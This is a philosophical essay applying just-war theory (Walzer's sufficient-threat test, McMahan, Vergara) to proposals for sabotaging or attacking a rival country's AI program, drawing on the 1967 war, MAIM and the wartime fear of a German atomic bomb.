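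His own objection concerns the people who would kill and die. An army preparing to attack is already part of a hostile plan. But in a preventive war, soldiers kill men who may never threaten them and who are doing only what any peacetime army does. Fear of what those men might do later does not give anyone the right to kill them. In *Preventive war is wrong*, Reichberg and Syse (2025) draw on Grotius to make a similar criticism of the June 2025 attacks on Iran, and warn that nothing spurs people to do wrong more than the fear of being wronged.

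If fear is not enough, a government needs evidence of what its neighbour intends. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, writing in the 1750s with the War of the Spanish Succession in mind, looked for a record of "injustice, rapacity, pride, ambition", a large coming gain in power, and a refusal to give guarantees. Louis XIV met all three criteria. Yet Vattel admitted that events had shown the allies to be "too suspicious", and Walzer thinks the criteria were flawed. A state may gain power without planning to, and the Spanish had invited the Duke of Anjou for their own reasons. Louis's refusal to make promises showed at most what he hoped for. Britain could have formed a closer alliance with Austria and waited to see what he did.

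Walzer is rather kind to Louis. In February 1701 French troops took over fortresses in the Spanish Netherlands where Dutch garrisons had been guarding against a French invasion, and that September Louis recognised the exiled Stuart claimant as king of England. The allies could cite these acts as well as their fears. Walzer's objection to Vattel's criteria stands, because they would have allowed the war even if Louis had done neither. But 1701 is a less clear example of a war over power alone than he suggests.

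### Three weeks in 1967

By Walzer's account, the crisis of 1967 began with false Soviet reports that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. United Nations observers quickly denied the reports, but on 14 May Egypt put its forces on maximum alert and began a major build-up in the Sinai desert, next to Israel. Four days later it expelled the UN peacekeeping force there. On 22 May President Nasser announced he was closing the Straits of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea, to Israeli ships. Israel had said for ten years that it would treat this as a cause for war.

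Late that month Nasser declared that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. On 30 May King Hussein of Jordan placed his army under Egyptian command in the event of war. Syria had already agreed to a similar arrangement. Iraq joined the alliance on 4 June, and Israel attacked the next morning.

Israel's leaders knew most of this at the time, because Egypt did it in public. They had tried diplomacy, but Western governments would not force Nasser to back down. They did not know whether he meant to attack, and Walzer concedes that he probably didn't. Israeli troops later captured Egyptian plans for invading the Negev, in southern Israel, but Walzer thinks these were probably for a counter-attack or some later date. Nasser would have been delighted to keep the Straits closed and his army on the border without a war.

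Yitzhak Rabin, who had commanded Israel's armed forces, said much the same in 1968, telling a French newspaper that he did not believe Nasser had wanted war and that the two divisions Egypt sent into Sinai on 14 May were too few for an offensive. American intelligence agencies had expected Israel to win even if Egypt struck first. These judgements make it harder to accept Walzer's statement that foreign observers readily agreed Israel was in danger.

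Walzer answers that the danger lay in how the two armies were organised. Egypt could leave its long-serving regulars on the border indefinitely, but Israel could match them only by calling up reservists, who could not stay in uniform for long. Once the reservists went home, Israel would have been open to attack at any time Egypt chose. An estimate that a fully mobilised Israel would win in June therefore doesn't show that it would have been safe in September. Walzer concludes that states may use force against a threat of war when holding back would "seriously risk their territorial integrity or political independence".

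### Intent, preparation and the cost of waiting

Walzer's test of sufficient threat has three elements: "a manifest intent to injure", enough active preparation to make that intent "a positive danger", and a situation in which waiting, or doing anything except fighting, "greatly magnifies the risk". He compares them with Vattel's older signs.

| | Vattel | Walzer |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Past greed and ambition | Particular signs of hostility now |
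| Capacity | A large gain in power | Actual preparation for war |
| Time | Refusal to give guarantees about the future | Dangers that are already growing |

Walzer's requirements all concern the present, whereas Vattel considers a neighbour's past conduct and future strength. But Walzer requires less than Webster does, because he draws the line "at the point of sufficient threat" rather than at the point of imminent attack. He sets no time limit and describes only a period in which a government can still make choices but already feels constrained.

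He also lists acts that are not sufficient threats. Boasting by political leaders is not a threat unless they back it with something material. An ordinary arms race is not a threat unless one side breaks a limit that both had accepted, formally or tacitly. Insults do not justify war, and even small acts of violence may be a way of quarrelling within limits. Whether troop movements, alliances and blockades count depends on the circumstances.

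Intent is the most difficult element. If Nasser probably did not plan to attack, it seems odd to say he had a manifest intent to injure. Walzer answers that Nasser intended to put Israel in danger, said so often, and made military moves that served no more limited goal. "Intent to injure" therefore includes deliberately trying to make another country live at one's mercy, even if one would rather not fight. This reading is reasonable but broader than the words suggest, and a government could abuse it by describing any hostile deployment the same way.

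A sceptic might also suspect that Walzer chose his test to fit his case. In an interview with Haaretz (2026), he recalled touring the United States in the spring of 1967 to denounce the Vietnam War, then defending Israel just as passionately when it attacked. Some people called this inconsistent, so he wanted to explain that some wars are just and others are not. In the book he remarks that Vattel fitted his criteria very closely to the events of 1701, and a critic can say the same of Walzer and 1967. Walzer's criteria could still be right, since people often discover a principle by asking why one case seems different from another, but the suspicion is a reason to test them on wars he did not have in mind.

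A danger that fails the test may still justify something less than war. In his 2006 preface, Walzer thinks a government may use force short of war (coercive measures such as embargoes and no-fly zones) preventively against a brutal regime whose past aggression or massacres give reason to expect more. This standard is much closer to Vattel's than to sufficient threat. Walzer can accept weaker evidence here because these measures usually lack the unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences of war.

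### Revisions to the test

One revision would replace sufficient threat with sufficient risk, which combines how likely an attack is with how much harm it would do, most simply by multiplying the two. A 40 percent chance of a raid that kills 1,000 people has an expected toll of 400 deaths, while a 1 percent chance of an attack that kills a million has an expected toll of 10,000. Counting both likelihood and harm helps explain why Israel's position seemed so grave in June 1967, when an Egyptian attack was perhaps unlikely but a successful one might have ended the state.

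The difficulty with sufficient risk is that a large enough harm can make up for almost any lack of evidence. The Bush administration reasoned this way in its 2002 security strategy: "The greater the threat, the greater the risk of inaction". McMahan observes that the administration's main grounds for attacking Iraq were weapons of mass destruction, a recent history of aggressive war and hostile rhetoric, and that all of these also applied to the United States. Requiring a minimum likelihood before the size of the harm counts would avoid the worst results, though people would then disagree about the minimum.

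In *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, the philosopher Ezekiel Vergara argues that closeness in time should not count at all. He imagines a state that can repel a future attack only by striking immediately. In one version, the attack has a 5 percent chance of coming in three days, and in the other, a 95 percent chance of coming in ten years. Vergara thinks striking would be wrong in the first version and reasonable in the second, so the deciding factor must be certainty. He suspects that other writers share what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the "bias towards the near", the habit of caring less about something merely because it is further off. Parfit thought we should discount future events for being uncertain but not for being distant.

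On this view, force against a nearly certain attack is preemptive, however far off the attack, while force against an uncertain one is preventive and unjustified. Vergara compares preventive war to drunk driving, which is wrong because it puts others at risk, even when nobody gets hurt. He does not say how certain an attack must be for force to count as preemptive.

Vergara's example is persuasive, but it applies more to Webster than to Walzer, who had already dropped the requirement that an attack be imminent. It also assumes a certainty that governments never have. Suppose a government has decided to attack in ten years, and each year there is a one in ten chance that it will fall or change its mind. The chance that it will still attack is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. Vergara concedes that such knowledge may be impossible in practice and replies that imminence can be hard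 to judge too. That is true, but a government can photograph tanks near its border, whereas it has no such evidence of a decision its neighbour will make in ten years. Vergara's standard would probably also condemn Israel's attack in 1967, since by Walzer's account an Egyptian attack was far from certain.

McMahan asks instead whether the people under attack have done anything to lose their protection. He says they are liable to attack if they are morally responsible for an unjust threat. Suppose a test showed that a five-year-old was almost certain to become a serial killer, even after the best treatment. Society might have to keep the child away from other people, but this would wrong him, because he has not yet done anything. Most soldiers attacked in a preventive war are in a similar position. They may know nothing of their leaders' plans, and some will have left the army before anyone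 carries the plans out.

In McMahan's view, an earlier offence can change this. He imagines a violent husband who is holding his wife captive and will leave in two days for a year's military service. Two days of captivity alone would not justify killing him. But she reasonably fears that he will kill her before he goes, and by holding her he has made himself responsible for that danger, so she may kill him in his sleep. McMahan suggests that Egypt's closing of the Straits might have worked the same way. It violated Israel's rights, though not gravely enough to justify a war, and it made Egypt responsible for the greater danger that came with it.

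This defence of Israel is in one way better than Walzer's, because it relies on something Egypt did and not only on what Nasser wanted. It depends on whether the closure was a wrong. Egypt denied that it was, arguing that the two countries were still at war. Walzer replies that if they were, Israel needed no further justification for striking first. McMahan's argument also requires a fairly serious danger of attack, so it must still address Nasser's intentions. McMahan accepts that in principle even a private intention to kill can make someone liable, but he thinks the evidence about states is almost never good enough. To test this, he suggests counting how many predictions about governments in last year's newspapers came true.

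### Why a first strike needs less than a supreme emergency

The test of sufficient threat permits an attack on armed forces. Israel began the war by bombing Egyptian airfields and destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. If it had bombed the residential districts of Cairo to frighten Egyptians into giving way, the test would not have justified the attack, because noncombatant immunity binds both sides regardless of which side was justified in going to war.

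A sufficient threat, which justifies striking first, requires only a serious risk to a country's territory or independence. A supreme emergency requires a far worse danger because it may excuse or justify far worse acts. Israel in 1967 could argue that it faced more than a risk to its territory or independence, since Nasser had spoken of destroying it. But its army could win by lawful means, as it showed within six days, and Walzer allows no attack on the innocent while such means remain. On his view, Israel was entitled to strike first but was not in a supreme emergency.

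A danger too weak or too distant to justify attacking soldiers therefore usually cannot justify attacking civilians, though Walzer's remarks on nuclear weapons are an awkward exception. He calls the nuclear confrontation a permanent supreme emergency, although in most years neither side was preparing to attack. Neither had a right to strike first in those years, because waiting did not greatly magnify the risk and a first strike might have caused the catastrophe everyone feared. He defends threatening to kill civilians in that case, but not killing them. So the exception shows that an emergency can exist without a right to strike first, but it does not justify killing civilians over a danger that would not justify attacking an army.

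Accidents are another exception. Suppose a foreign laboratory is about to release a deadly germ through carelessness, and its government refuses all help. The danger is close and horrifying, but it fails the sufficient-threat test because nobody intends to injure anyone. Walzer leaves natural disasters aside when he defines a threat, and he discusses supreme emergency only in relation to enemies at war, so he may never have meant either test to cover such a case. We can safely infer that a danger that fails the sufficient-threat test also fails the supreme-emergency test only when the danger comes from what another state intends to do.

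The emergency claim about AI is mostly of that kind, so anyone who makes it should first be able to show that the rival has hostile intentions, is actively preparing to act on them, and will become much more dangerous if others wait.

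## Proposals to disable a rival's AI program

Since 2025, several strategists have discussed stopping another country's AI program by sabotage or force. Like Israel in 1967, a government that did this would be acting against a country that had not yet attacked it. The best-known work on the subject is *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. In August 2026, Jacob Stokes of CNAS, a Washington think tank, suggested that American policymakers hold an exercise on the question.

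### Sabotage as a prediction and as advice

"Superintelligence Strategy" is a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI. They argue that no great power will let a rival build superintelligence alone, because a rival that controlled the system could dominate everyone else, and losing control of it would endanger everyone. They call a rival's possession of vastly more powerful AI "a severe national security emergency". They expect states to disable such a project before it is finished, by covert sabotage, cyberattack or, as a last resort, physical attack.

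They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. The threat applies to any country that tries to pull far ahead, so at present mainly to the United States.

Hendrycks and his coauthors think that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, and that governments should make it more stable. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the prediction from the advice. He breaks the prediction into three steps, with the United States in front and China responding:

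1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone (70 percent).
2. China therefore sabotages American AI and delays it by at least six months (60 percent, given the first step).
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent, given the first two).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as predicted. Delaney counts China as losing nearly all its power if either the Chinese Communist Party is driven from office or the country stops being a great power. Only the first could be a loss of self-government, and even that is doubtful because the party does not let the Chinese people choose their rulers. The second is a loss of primacy, so China might sabotage American AI to prevent a loss much like the one Britain suffered after 1945.

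*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) reaches a similar prediction with game theory. In its model of the race, mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, even though both countries would grow faster if they cooperated. But predicting that states will sabotage each other doesn't settle whether they may. Many governments would probably have joined the War of the Spanish Succession, for example, though Walzer thinks nobody should have fought it.

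The advice to threaten sabotage is easier to defend. If every government believed that a dash for superintelligence would fail, perhaps none would attempt one, and no sabotage would be needed. The threat is also aimed at machines, whereas nuclear deterrence, which Walzer defends only reluctantly, threatens to kill millions of civilians. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might build data centres far from military bases and essential civilian services, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war.

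In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, doubts that the threat is believable. He argues that neither country could disable the hundreds of sites involved without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that neither could be sure how far the other had got, and that a country that reached superintelligence quickly enough could stop the attack. If he is right, MAIM would leave both countries preparing for war without making either slow down.

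### An exercise on stopping China

Stokes recommends a "scenario exercise" on "when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI". This falls short of recommending intervention, since governments rehearse many things they hope never to do, and an exercise might convince its participants that no intervention would work. "Intervene" could also mean anything from an embargo to an air strike. But the phrase "when and how" presupposes that an occasion for intervening may arise, and whether one could arise is the main moral question.

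CNAS defines AGI as AI that reaches human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. A system that did office work, wrote software and answered legal questions might qualify, but it would fall far short of giving a state the strategic monopoly that Hendrycks and his coauthors fear. An intervention to stop China from developing AGI could therefore come long before China posed that danger.

He also recommends talking to China about AGI through diplomatic channels and planning how to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. This suggests that he does not think a Chinese AGI would end American independence.

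*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised a simulated National Security Advisor about a Chinese crash program to build AGI. Participants who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, and their judgments depended heavily on how much time they thought was left. This is a reason for caution about what such exercises can teach, because whoever writes the scenario decides how fast AI advances and can largely determine whether the players want to intervene.

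### Whether building AI shows an intent to injure

The first condition in Walzer's test of sufficient threat is "a manifest intent to injure". Building AI does not show that intent, since companies in many countries build it to make money. If it did, Beijing would have at least as good a case against the United States as the United States has against China, because the American program is larger.

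Hendrycks and his coauthors expect states to sabotage a rival's AI program specifically in response to a bid for strategic monopoly. A government that sought such a monopoly would be trying to put every other country at its mercy. Walzer attributed roughly this intent to Nasser, who probably did not want a war. A government that openly set out to make its neighbours defenceless might therefore meet the first part of the test before it had decided to attack anyone.

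But someone would have to show that China is doing this. CNAS judges that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not, and may never be, the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley. If public statements were enough, the case against the United States would be stronger, because its government has announced a race for "global dominance" in AI and a congressional commission has called for a crash program to build AGI. Americans would answer that these phrases refer to markets and technical leadership. Walzer agrees that boasts are not threats, and Chinese officials' talk of leading the world should be read just as charitably.

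China's statements and actions toward other countries would be better evidence of intent. Its threats against Taiwan are such evidence, and they would be stronger evidence if its army were building an invasion plan around a particular AI system. Such a plan would be a reason to arm Taiwan, and perhaps to treat the system as a military target if China attacked, but it would not show that China intended to injure the United States by training a better model.

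Hendrycks and his coauthors also fear that a rival will lose control of its system, which could cause harm that nobody intended. The rival would then be like a man who stores explosives in the cellar of an apartment building. If he refuses to move them and the police won't come, his neighbours may break in and remove them, because he is responsible for the risk whatever his intentions. This seems a better argument for sabotage than the one from hostile intent, but it applies to every careless developer in every country. A government could hardly justify wrecking a rival's project on these grounds while rushing ahead with its own.

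### Preparation in buildings that everyone uses

In May 1967 the Egyptian army moved openly into the Sinai. Military preparations involving AI would be much harder to recognise, because the same data centre may run a chatbot and help an air force choose targets at different times, while looking the same from outside.

Walzer distinguishes workers who make what soldiers need to fight from those who make what soldiers, like everyone else, need to live. In his view, an army may bomb a tank factory but not a plant that cans soldiers' food. A general-purpose AI system fits both categories, since the same model might plan a missile strike and schedule surgeries at a hospital. Disabling it could harm patients who have no part in any war, and the engineers who maintain it would mostly be civilians working for a private company.

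Clearer signs of preparation would appear later, when a government put AI into its weapons, rehearsed an attack on another country's deterrent or moved its forces. Until then, outsiders could see only that its AI systems were improving. CNAS recommends better tracking of the inputs to AGI and of performance thresholds for the best systems. Such tracking would be useful for judging how capable Chinese AI was, but it would not reveal what China meant to do with it. Walzer rejected Vattel's use of a neighbour's growing power as a justification for war.

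Waiting for clearer signs might be risky if the weapon were software, because no troop movements would warn its victims. That is a good reason to protect networks now. An attempt to disarm a nuclear power would probably also need new hardware, which would give more warning.

### Whether waiting makes things worse

The third part of the test is whether waiting, or doing anything except fighting, would greatly increase the danger. Mazarr thinks it would not. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to be far better in some fields than others. If so, no single month would be the last chance to act.

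Since Mazarr wrote in February 2026, METR has found evidence that AI research is speeding up, which makes it riskier to count on a slow transition. His point about unevenness has held up better in METR's tests. He concedes that leaders who expected a sudden leap might attack even if they were wrong.

American officials faced a similar choice about China's nuclear program in the 1960s. In 1963 President Kennedy, alarmed by the program, had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting against it together. Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack on the program, and China tested its first bomb the next month. Mao Zedong's government had recently caused a famine that killed tens of millions, and Mao had spoken of nuclear war as something China could survive. China kept a fairly small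 arsenal for decades and has never used a nuclear weapon.

A Chinese bomb did not threaten to disarm the United States in the way superintelligence might, but the officials who wanted to strike China's nuclear program in 1964 also faced a brutal government and a weapon that could destroy cities. Deterrence turned out to be enough, though nobody could be sure of that at the time, and an attack might have brought on the war they feared.

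Several other responses to AI are available now. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, without trying either to win the race or to slow it. Mazarr would add better intelligence, investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and stronger protection for essential services. These measures would take time, but so would any benefit from sabotage, which usually only delays a rival's program. Even Delaney counts a delay of six months as success. A government that used those six months to improve its defences could have started that work six months earlier without the sabotage.

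### When leaders are likely to attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, examines when leaders would attack, rather than when they should. It sets out a framework of variables and applies it to three scenarios. Each of the four main variables has a rough counterpart in the ethics of war.

| What leaders would consider | An attack is more likely if they expect | Related moral question |
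|---|---|---|
| The coming shift in power | A large, fast and lasting shift | Does waiting greatly raise the risk? |
| How well an attack would work | It to halt their country's relative decline | Is there a real prospect of success? |
| What an attack would cost | Little danger of a general war | Is the harm proportionate? |
| Whether conflict is inevitable | War, or extreme demands from a stronger rival | Does the rival intend to injure? |

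None of the four variables corresponds to active preparation. Leaders who considered only them might attack a country that had done nothing except get better at AI, if they were convinced that it would turn on them later.

Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state that already has AGI is more likely to attack to stop a rival from catching up than a state without it is to attack to prevent a rival's monopoly. A later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

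A strike by the leading country to preserve its monopoly on AGI would also be the hardest to justify. If it lost the monopoly, it would be in roughly the position of the United States after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, facing a dangerous rival but able to deter it. The leader would therefore be fighting for its primacy, while the weaker country could at least argue that its independence was at stake. Yet on this analysis the weaker country is less likely to strike first. If the United States builds AGI first, as most forecasters expect, the intervention that Stokes wants to rehearse might be a response to a Chinese attempt to catch up.

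Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, highlights another of the study's findings, that preventive attacks are most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the advantage to last. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for government advisers, because their job includes telling leaders how powerful AI may become, but doing so may make those leaders readier to attack. People who make the emergency claim face the same dilemma, since persuading both Washington and Beijing would raise the chance of the war that each government is trying to avoid.

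### Promises from the country in front

A leading country could reduce this danger by convincing its rivals that it would not destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do so. It defines "trampling" as using a decisive strategic advantage to end another country's existence as a state, and restraint as a decision not to threaten trampling, even if AI would make it easy.

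The simplest way for a government to reassure its rival is to make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Suppose, on some scale, an aggressive government values conquering its rival at 100 and would lose 10 by breaking its word. It will make the promise, wait until it is strong enough, and then break it. Its rival can foresee this, so the promise would be reassuring only if the penalty for breaking it were larger than the value of conquest. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary penalties would be large enough, partly because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy if the country gained by it.

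They describe two further difficulties. The first, which they call the power-shift problem, is that a country's behaviour while others can resist it is weak evidence of how it would behave once they could not. A fine that looks enormous today might also be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. The second, the type-shift problem, is that governments change. A president who sincerely means to leave China alone may have a successor who doesn't, or may develop new ambitions once victory looks easy.

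A stronger kind of commitment, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, would make trampling very difficult or impossible. They discuss, for example, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI systems behave. Delaney suggests forbidding the systems to help overthrow foreign governments and having them enforce the same rule on their successors. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit. A rival would also need a way to check that the systems inside American military networks followed the rule.

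These difficulties are most serious if the rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, and real governments would be much less sure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing sees a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 40 percent chance that it would then use the advantage to dominate China. The combined risk is 10 percent. If Beijing would go to war over any risk above 8 percent, promises and safeguards that cut the 40 percent to 30 would reduce the combined risk to 7.5 percent, and Beijing would not go to war. The promises would not have to last forever, because China might expect to catch up.

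Patell and Guest deny that such restraint would be a favour to an enemy, since the United States would gain by avoiding a terrible war. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win.

If China were ahead, the United States could ask for similar assurances, though it would have reason to distrust them. In 1984 China promised Britain that Hong Kong would keep its own system for fifty years after the 1997 handover, but in 2020 it imposed a security law that ended most of the city's political freedom. Even so, a government that has never asked for assurances or offered any cannot claim that sabotage is its only remaining choice. In May 2026 the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, so the two governments could still seek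 assurances from each other.

### Force short of war

In his 2006 preface, Walzer bases his case for force short of war on how the United States and its allies contained Iraq between 1991 and 2003. They imposed an embargo, backed United Nations weapons inspections, and flew patrols that kept Iraqi aircraft out of the north and south of the country. He thinks this system prevented both weapons development and mass murder, and so made the invasion of 2003 unnecessary.

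International law treats stopping ships at sea and bombing air defences as acts of war. Walzer argues that people can still tell them apart from actual war by common sense, and he compares Iraq before and after March 2003 to show the difference. His argument against preventive war does not cover these measures, because their consequences are usually more limited. He also rejects the idea that force must always be a last resort, since a government can use limited force to avoid a war.

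Walzer's first condition is that a brutal regime has a record of aggression or massacre. He also thinks the aim should be to contain the regime, although outsiders may hope that its own people will replace it. He wants other countries to share the work. One state may have to act alone, but embargoes in particular need wide support, and he blames the collapse of containment in Iraq partly on governments that left nearly all of it to the Americans. Finally, those who use force must protect civilians much as they would in war, and Walzer finds no justification for a blockade that deprives civilians of food or medicine.

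China partly meets the first condition because it represses people at home, invaded Vietnam in 1979 and threatens Taiwan. Whether this record gives enough reason to expect aggression is debatable.

Export controls do not have to meet this condition. The embargo Walzer discusses would involve stopping other people's ships, whereas a country that refuses to sell its own chips is only declining to trade, and no country has a right to its rival's best technology. The United States could justify such controls against a government that was merely unfriendly, provided they did more good than harm. Controls on advanced AI chips do not starve anyone, but if AI became essential to medicine, Walzer's concern for civilians would be a reason to keep the controls narrow. His point about sharing the work also applies, because controls on chipmaking equipment are of little use if Dutch and Japanese firms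 sell what American firms may not.

A measure that is easy to justify can still be dangerous. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil in response to Japanese expansion in Asia. The United States was entitled to do this, but Japan's leaders decided to seize oil elsewhere before their reserves ran out, and attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

Sabotage is much closer to the kind of force Walzer had in mind, because it destroys property inside another country. The best precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have been responsible. As far as is known, it killed nobody, and it did not start a war. A similar operation against a secret military project, carried out to prevent an attack on Taiwan, might satisfy Walzer's conditions. An operation against a commercial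 data centre would be much harder to defend, since it would harm civilian customers and the link to any future aggression would be a guess.

Controls, sabotage and the bombing of data centres do not involve deliberately killing civilians, so their defenders do not need to prove a supreme emergency. Controls need only be sensible policy, and sabotage needs evidence of likely aggression. Bombing a data centre would be an act of war, and would need at least a sufficient threat to justify it.

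### Sabotage between nuclear powers

Iran had no nuclear weapons when Stuxnet damaged its centrifuges, and neither did Iraq under containment. Walzer permits limited force only if it is expected to stay limited, which is much less certain between the United States and China. Delaney points out that AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economic and military power, so its government may see an attack as more serious than the attacker intended. It might conclude that the sabotage was the start of a larger war.

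Rendall and colleagues warn that secrecy could lead a country to overestimate its chances in a confrontation, because it might not know that an enemy had already compromised its systems. They also fear that weaker states losing ground might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, built to ensure retaliation if its leaders died, is a partial precedent.

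Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of the same researchers, argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that better security could make MAIM less stable. If data centres became very resistant to covert sabotage, MAIM would rest on threats of missile attack alone, which they call "a dangerously unstable situation". Mazarr adds that mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both to stay ready to strike first. He and his colleagues expect "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" because there is no agreed threshold for an attack.

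Sabotaging a rival's AI program might not lead to war. Countries already launch cyberattacks on each other without going to war, and no two nuclear powers have fought a major war. Delaney adds that vague limits can deter, since Russia holds back even though it does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft. A government that began with minor sabotage could also show how seriously it took the danger and leave time to negotiate.

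These points support the view that minor sabotage would probably not lead to war. But it would be unlikely to stop a determined superpower from building superintelligence, and the attacks that might succeed are the most likely to provoke retaliation. Even assuming China had delayed American AI by six months or more, Delaney gives only a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Otherwise, it would continue its program and, in some cases, retaliate.

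In discussing the case for invading Iraq, Walzer says that leaders are not morally allowed to be optimistic about the harm a war will do, because other people bear the risk. The same rule should apply to a government that plans to sabotage a nuclear-armed state's AI program and expects that state not to escalate. If the government is wrong, the people of both countries could face the destruction of their cities, which would be a supreme emergency on any reading.

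## The German atomic bomb and Iraq's weapons: how much evidence an emergency claim needs

A government that sabotages or attacks a rival's program acts on beliefs about that program that may be wrong. During the Second World War, Allied scientists believed that Germany might soon have an atomic bomb. In 2003 the American and British governments said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Both beliefs turned out to be false. Few people blame the scientists for their mistake, but the case against Iraq has become a standard example of how not to go to war.

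### The fear of a German bomb

German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938. In August 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and persuaded Albert Einstein to sign it. They warned that a single bomb of a new type, brought in by boat, might destroy a whole port. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a history of early atomic intelligence, shows how careful the letter was. They called such bombs conceivable but "much less certain" than a chain reaction, and they asked only for an official to keep in touch with the physicists and help them find money. Szilard had a little evidence of German interest. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and the father of one of its leading young physicists was a senior diplomat. Roosevelt appointed a committee, and by November 1941 the government had spent about $300,000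 on fission research.

By the summer of 1942 the scientists had more reasons to worry. The Dutch physicist Peter Debye, whom the Germans had forced out of his institute in Berlin, reported that almost everyone in Germany who knew about atomic physics was now going in and out of the institute. Germany had probably captured hundreds of tons of Belgian uranium. It also held a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which is useful in reactors. It still had Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, who had worked on poison gas in the First World War, and Werner Heisenberg, who had toured the United States in 1939 and turned down every job he was offered.

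All of this was consistent with a large German bomb program, but none of it showed that one existed. The scientists inferred German progress partly from their own. New American calculations suggested that a bomb would need less uranium than they had thought, and they assumed that the Germans, who had started earlier, knew this too. They had also learned how to make plutonium, another fuel for a bomb. Arthur Compton, who was leading the early American work, wrote in June that if the Germans knew as much about producing it, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Rumours added to the fear, including a third-hand report, passed on by Szilard, that the Germans already had a chain reaction going. They never achieved one. Some scientists in Chicago were so afraid of a radioactive attack at Christmas that they sent their families to the country.

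That same June, the German uranium committee decided that separating uranium isotopes was too difficult in wartime and turned to reactors for ships. Heisenberg later guessed that Germany spent about 5 million marks on nuclear research during the war, and 200 or 300 million on rockets.

### What the Allies did about it

The Allies did not know about this decision. That August the US Army took over the bomb work and began the Manhattan Project. The Allies also attacked the Norwegian plant. Commandos damaged it in February 1943. The Germans repaired it, and in November American bombers struck it, killing more than twenty Norwegian civilians. Three months later saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany, killing fourteen Norwegians. HistoryNet lists the speed of the repairs among the good reasons to fear a German bomb.

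They also tried to find out whether they were right. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, took charge of atomic intelligence in 1943 and helped set up a mission called Alsos. It followed the Allied armies across Europe, looking for German scientists and their papers. Its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, got the job partly because he knew nothing about the American project, so he couldn't reveal its secrets if the Germans caught him.

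The Alsos mission reached Strasbourg on 25 November 1944, eight months before the first American bomb test, and found several German physicists hiding in a hospital, dressed as medical staff. They would not talk, but they had left behind letters and notes full of professional gossip. Goudsmit worked out from these that the Germans had only recently begun building a reactor and were about as far along as the Americans had been in 1940. *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* (Quinn, 2014) quotes him as later calling the evidence "irrefutable".

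The Americans checked this result by sending an agent, Moe Berg, with a pistol to a lecture Heisenberg gave in Zurich in December. Berg had orders to kill Heisenberg if he became convinced Germany was close to a bomb. The lecture was about an unrelated branch of physics that Berg could not follow. At a dinner afterwards, he heard Heisenberg say that Germany had all but lost the war. The two then walked back together, talking about physics, and Berg left him unharmed.

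### After the reason had gone

Walzer writes that the discovery about Germany ended the scientists' "own supreme emergency", but their program continued. Einstein later said that he "would never have lifted a finger" if he had known the Germans would fail.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined because he thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. In March 1944 he was shocked to hear Groves say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat stayed because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut, as he explains in an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*. When he learned late that year that they had given up, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Before he left, security officers accused him of spying. He easily refuted their file of accusations, but they forbade him to discuss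 his reasons for leaving. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist who left on moral grounds.

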